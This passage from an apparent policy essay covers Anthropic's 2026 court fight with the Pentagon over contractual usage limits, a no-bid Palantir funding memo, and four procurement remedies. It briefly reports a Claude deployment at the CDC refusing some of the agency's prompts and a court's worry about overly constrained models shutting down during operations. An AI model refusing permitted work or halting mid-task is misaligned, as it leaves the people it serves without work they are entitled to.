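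The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had. Lin found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department and its cloud suppliers also tested each new version. The federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a second designation under a different law, focused on later versions. Anthropic shapes each one through training, and the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

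Both descriptions can be true, because a vendor may have no control over today's model but a great deal over next year's. An earlier incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows how that can affect a client. The agency's commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that anyone meant to obstruct the agency.

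The government's lawyers made a more worrying admission in July when they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not properly evaluate one, Fortune (2026) reports. If so, replacing Anthropic with a more accommodating company wouldn't help much. An "any lawful use" clause lets the client decide what to do with a model without helping it find out what the model has learned to pursue.

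Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views. It called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge thought Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

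On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

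The Pentagon could read, dispute and reject Anthropic's two limits, but the deputy director could not do the same with a threshold in a configuration file. Open refusal is the easiest kind of vendor influence for a client to contest, but the appeals court's ruling could discourage it, at least in defence work. The Michigan judge in the MiDAS case held that a contractor with reason to doubt an instruction can't simply follow orders. A military contractor with such doubts now risks being sued if it obeys and excluded if it openly refuses.

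### "Funding Palantir"

The Pentagon treated another supplier very differently in August 2026. A leaked memo headed "Funding Palantir" directed up to $243.9 million to the company without a competition and cited none of the legal grounds for skipping one, according to *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the memo came from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and covers funding through 2027. The memo also ordered defence bodies to find uses for Palantir's software, according to *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026).

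Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*, traces the memo to a new Pentagon programme but found that officials left many questions unanswered. One could reasonably defend the memo with an argument like Bartlett's for a single shared platform in the NHS, and on the grounds that a competition would take time.

A unit ordered to find a use for a product will start with the product and look for problems that suit it, and Palantir's engineers would be the obvious people to help. NHS England's uptake target had a similar weakness. Each new use would also make it harder to stop using the software. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although public money helped to develop it.

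Feinberg answers to an elected president, so the principle that elected governments should set military policy supports his authority to choose a supplier, but he still has to give reasons. Competition rules require officials to justify in writing buying from a single company, and that document is one of the few places where outsiders could check whether the need came before the product.

### Four remedies and what they cost

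Reformers mostly propose ways to make choices visible or reversible. Nobody has run a trial comparing agencies that adopted these proposals with agencies that didn't, so the evidence comes from projects that happened to use similar measures.

The proposal that would take the least work is to keep a written record of value choices as the team works. For the fraud score, the record would list the targets the engineers considered, whom each would flag, and why they chose one over the others. If one official and one engineer spent two hours on each of the eight choices between the policy aim and the running system, the record would take 32 person-hours. The Oracle researchers' transcripts and NHS England's written rule for combining data sources show that such records can be useful.

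However, a data pipeline may involve hundreds of small decisions, and a record of them all would be unreadable. Mulligan and Bamberger's test would keep the record short by limiting it to choices that bind the agency later and have legal consequences. Vendors may also withhold information for fear of competitors, as some did with the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. An agency could ease that fear by publishing the target and threshold while keeping the code confidential.

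A second proposal is for a named official to approve the target and threshold. This doesn't always prevent failures, as Michigan's MiDAS went wrong even though the agency's director had final approval. A signature does make it easier to find out who was responsible. To improve the decision, the official needs to compare the alternatives, for example by seeing how many honest claimants each threshold would flag. Requiring approval also causes delay, since a change that takes an engineer a minute might wait a week. An official could instead approve a range and let the engineers adjust the threshold within it.

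The evidence is better for giving the client control of the tests, since the customer's own questions in the Oracle study exposed failures that a public benchmark missed. But tests held by the agency can't correct a bad target if they also count every recovered overpayment as fraud. Experienced investigators would have to review old files and label them correctly, which would take them away from current cases.

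Rights to code help less than their supporters suggest when the code depends on the vendor's platform, as the NHS has found with its own applications. Buyers with little bargaining power also find these rights harder to get, because a vendor may turn down a contract with demanding terms or charge more for code it can't resell.

The last proposal is a duty to hand over the system in working order. Vought tells agencies to start carrying out a contract's exit terms as soon as they decide not to extend it. That is late for embedded work, because the engineer who understands the name-matching step may have left a year earlier. Removing a system quickly can also be hard. In March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, but in late October Toh and Mullins cited media reports that the military was still struggling to remove it from critical systems.

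Rehearsing a handover while the vendor is still under contract would expose such problems earlier. The agency could hold back part of the final payment until its own staff, or another company, had rebuilt the fraud score from the documentation and changed its target. This would require money, some of the engineers' time, and skilled staff. Toh and Mullins want the military to rebuild its own expertise, but they accept that doing so will be inefficient and expensive at first.
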